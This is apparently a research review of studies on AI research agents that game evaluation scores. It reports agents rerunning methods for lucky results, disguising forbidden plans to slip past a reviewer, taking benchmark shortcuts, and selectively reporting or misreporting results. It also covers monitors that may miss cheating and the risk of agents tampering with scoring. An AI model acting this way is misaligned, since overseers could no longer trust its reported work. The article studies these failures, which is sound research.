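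On each benchmark (a standard test), a method was measured by the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that covers 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, because the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.4. The ordinary average would be 57%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero, so an agent gains little by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

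The agents never saw the questions in these benchmarks, and a separate held-out benchmark was hidden from them entirely. The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winners. They tested the winners with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

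Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered a lot. When agents working on resistance to hidden instructions had only one benchmark to improve, their best method covered 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones.

The highest-scoring methods were not clearly the best. On Petri's deception measure, scored out of 10 with lower being safer, the untrained model got 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking got 5.4, and the winner got 5.7. For hidden instructions, the untrained model got 8.7, the middle method 2.5, and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues rated only four methods for each problem, so they don't treat this as firm evidence that the top of the ranking is mostly noise.

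The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it just as it inflates the best of 20 seeds.

### What the checks missed

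A model can appear safer by refusing to answer, so Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made larger models refuse too many harmless requests. In one week-long run, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but failed this check, while the best method that passed got 21.6. The researchers could block this shortcut in advance because they expected it, unlike the shortcuts that surprised them in April.

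Another check rejected methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but it was too coarse to detect moderate losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten of the reported methods, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each method still passed, because the samples could reliably reveal only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. It is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance alone. If reducing this ability raises a model's safety score, selecting the highest scorer will favour methods that reduce it as much as the check allows.

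An AI monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score. One evidently knew that the method was not improving, because it wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat, reached the top three in its ranking.

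The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor ran on the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since this model still tends to write down what it is doing, though future models might not do so.

### Systems that favour good test results

Software can also select on a score because of how people built it, regardless of what the model inside it would do on its own. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that plan experiments, run them and write papers. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither program could have seen it before.

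To look for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues ranked five finished experiments by their results on the training and development data. Normally, the experiments that did best on that data also did best on the final test. They then reversed the test results, giving the best experiment the worst test score and so on, and asked each program to choose again.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
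|---|---|---|
| Best in development, original test results | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best in development, reversed test results | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development, original test results | 1% | 0% |
| Worst in development, reversed test results | 10% | 49% |

A program that ignored the test results would have chosen the same experiments both times. Some of the change might be reasonable, since a method that does well in development and badly on the test deserves suspicion. But The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst development results about half the time, which is much harder to justify. If it does this across many experiments, it will report the ones that did well on the test by chance.

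The audit found less evidence of other faults. To check for data leakage, where information about the test answers gets into training, Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so that even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. Four of the 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more, but the program had not looked at the test answers. It had often replaced the data with a small sample or with examples of its own, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

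They also found no deliberate misuse of metrics, though Agent Laboratory was careless about which ones it reported. The researchers gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy. In all 20 runs that listed one of them first, it reported only that measure, whether or not this made the results look better. When they swapped the order, it usually reported both.

Readers would struggle to notice these faults. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers was right 51% of the time when judging whether a paper had a given fault, which is about chance. With the code and logs, it was right 74% of the time. The researchers planted some of the faults, so real ones might be easier or harder to find.

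### Two projects with no score to climb

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for similar behaviour in a more open-ended setting and did not find it. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personality traits of language models and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing time for experiments, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

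Before seeing any results, seven of 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. But the team read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, by which they meant hiding or misrepresenting work to support a more appealing conclusion. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

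Graders still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and abandoned them after weak results. With such low statistical power, even an honest researcher who gives up after one failure will discard many true ideas.

Whether the agents avoided hacking also depends on how hacking is defined. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking, because it produced a finished paper without answering the question. When AI reviewing tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

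### The score, the model or the task

An instant numerical score makes cheating easier because an agent can rerun a method and immediately see whether the score rose, so it can find what raises the score without understanding why. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied received AI reviews, some with scores, but raising those scores was slower and required changing the paper. The agents mostly responded to the reviews by adding caveats.

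The comparison with the August study weakly supports this. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain the difference. But even when the agents had a score to raise, the monitor flagged only about one attempt in 40, and two projects are a small sample for finding behavior that rare. The teams also searched for cheating in different ways.

Models differ a great deal in how often they take shortcuts on the same tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with shortcuts that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Anthropic's April experiment, took the shortcut in 76% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 21%. Part of that gap arose because Kimi often ran no experiments. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, its rate was 47%.

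*PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents ten hours to train a small model. An AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for breaking the rules on data or models 12 times in 84 runs, and never flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The task mattered even more in BAITBENCH. On average, the agents cheated 82.5% of the time when they could look up the answer for a familiar source, and 16.3% of the time when the data contained no pattern to learn. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60% to 54%. None of these studies tested the same agent on the same project with and without a score, which would be the clearest test.

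The agents had no careers, and nobody had told them which conclusion to prefer, as in the experiments on immigration. But the researchers had told them to raise a score, which differs from training them on it. An instruction applies to the current task and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training changes the parameters so that the model is more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, possibly on other tasks too. An agent told to raise its PGR might pick lucky seeds because it takes the instruction literally, while one trained on PGR might pick them out of habit, even when asked for an honest estimate.

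Companies may already have trained these models on other tasks with automatic scores, so some of the behaviour could be a habit from that training. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pursued reward more strongly could tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report. They add that their own agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Selecting agents by score doesn't necessarily make them cheat more, although blind copying of high scorers ruined the simulated laboratories. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and kept the versions that earned better grades. The researchers tested the agents on a kind of task not used in the selection, writing fast code for graphics chips. The original agent cheated in 55% of cases, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%. A version designed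 by people also cheated in 39%. The researchers don't know which software changes caused the drop.
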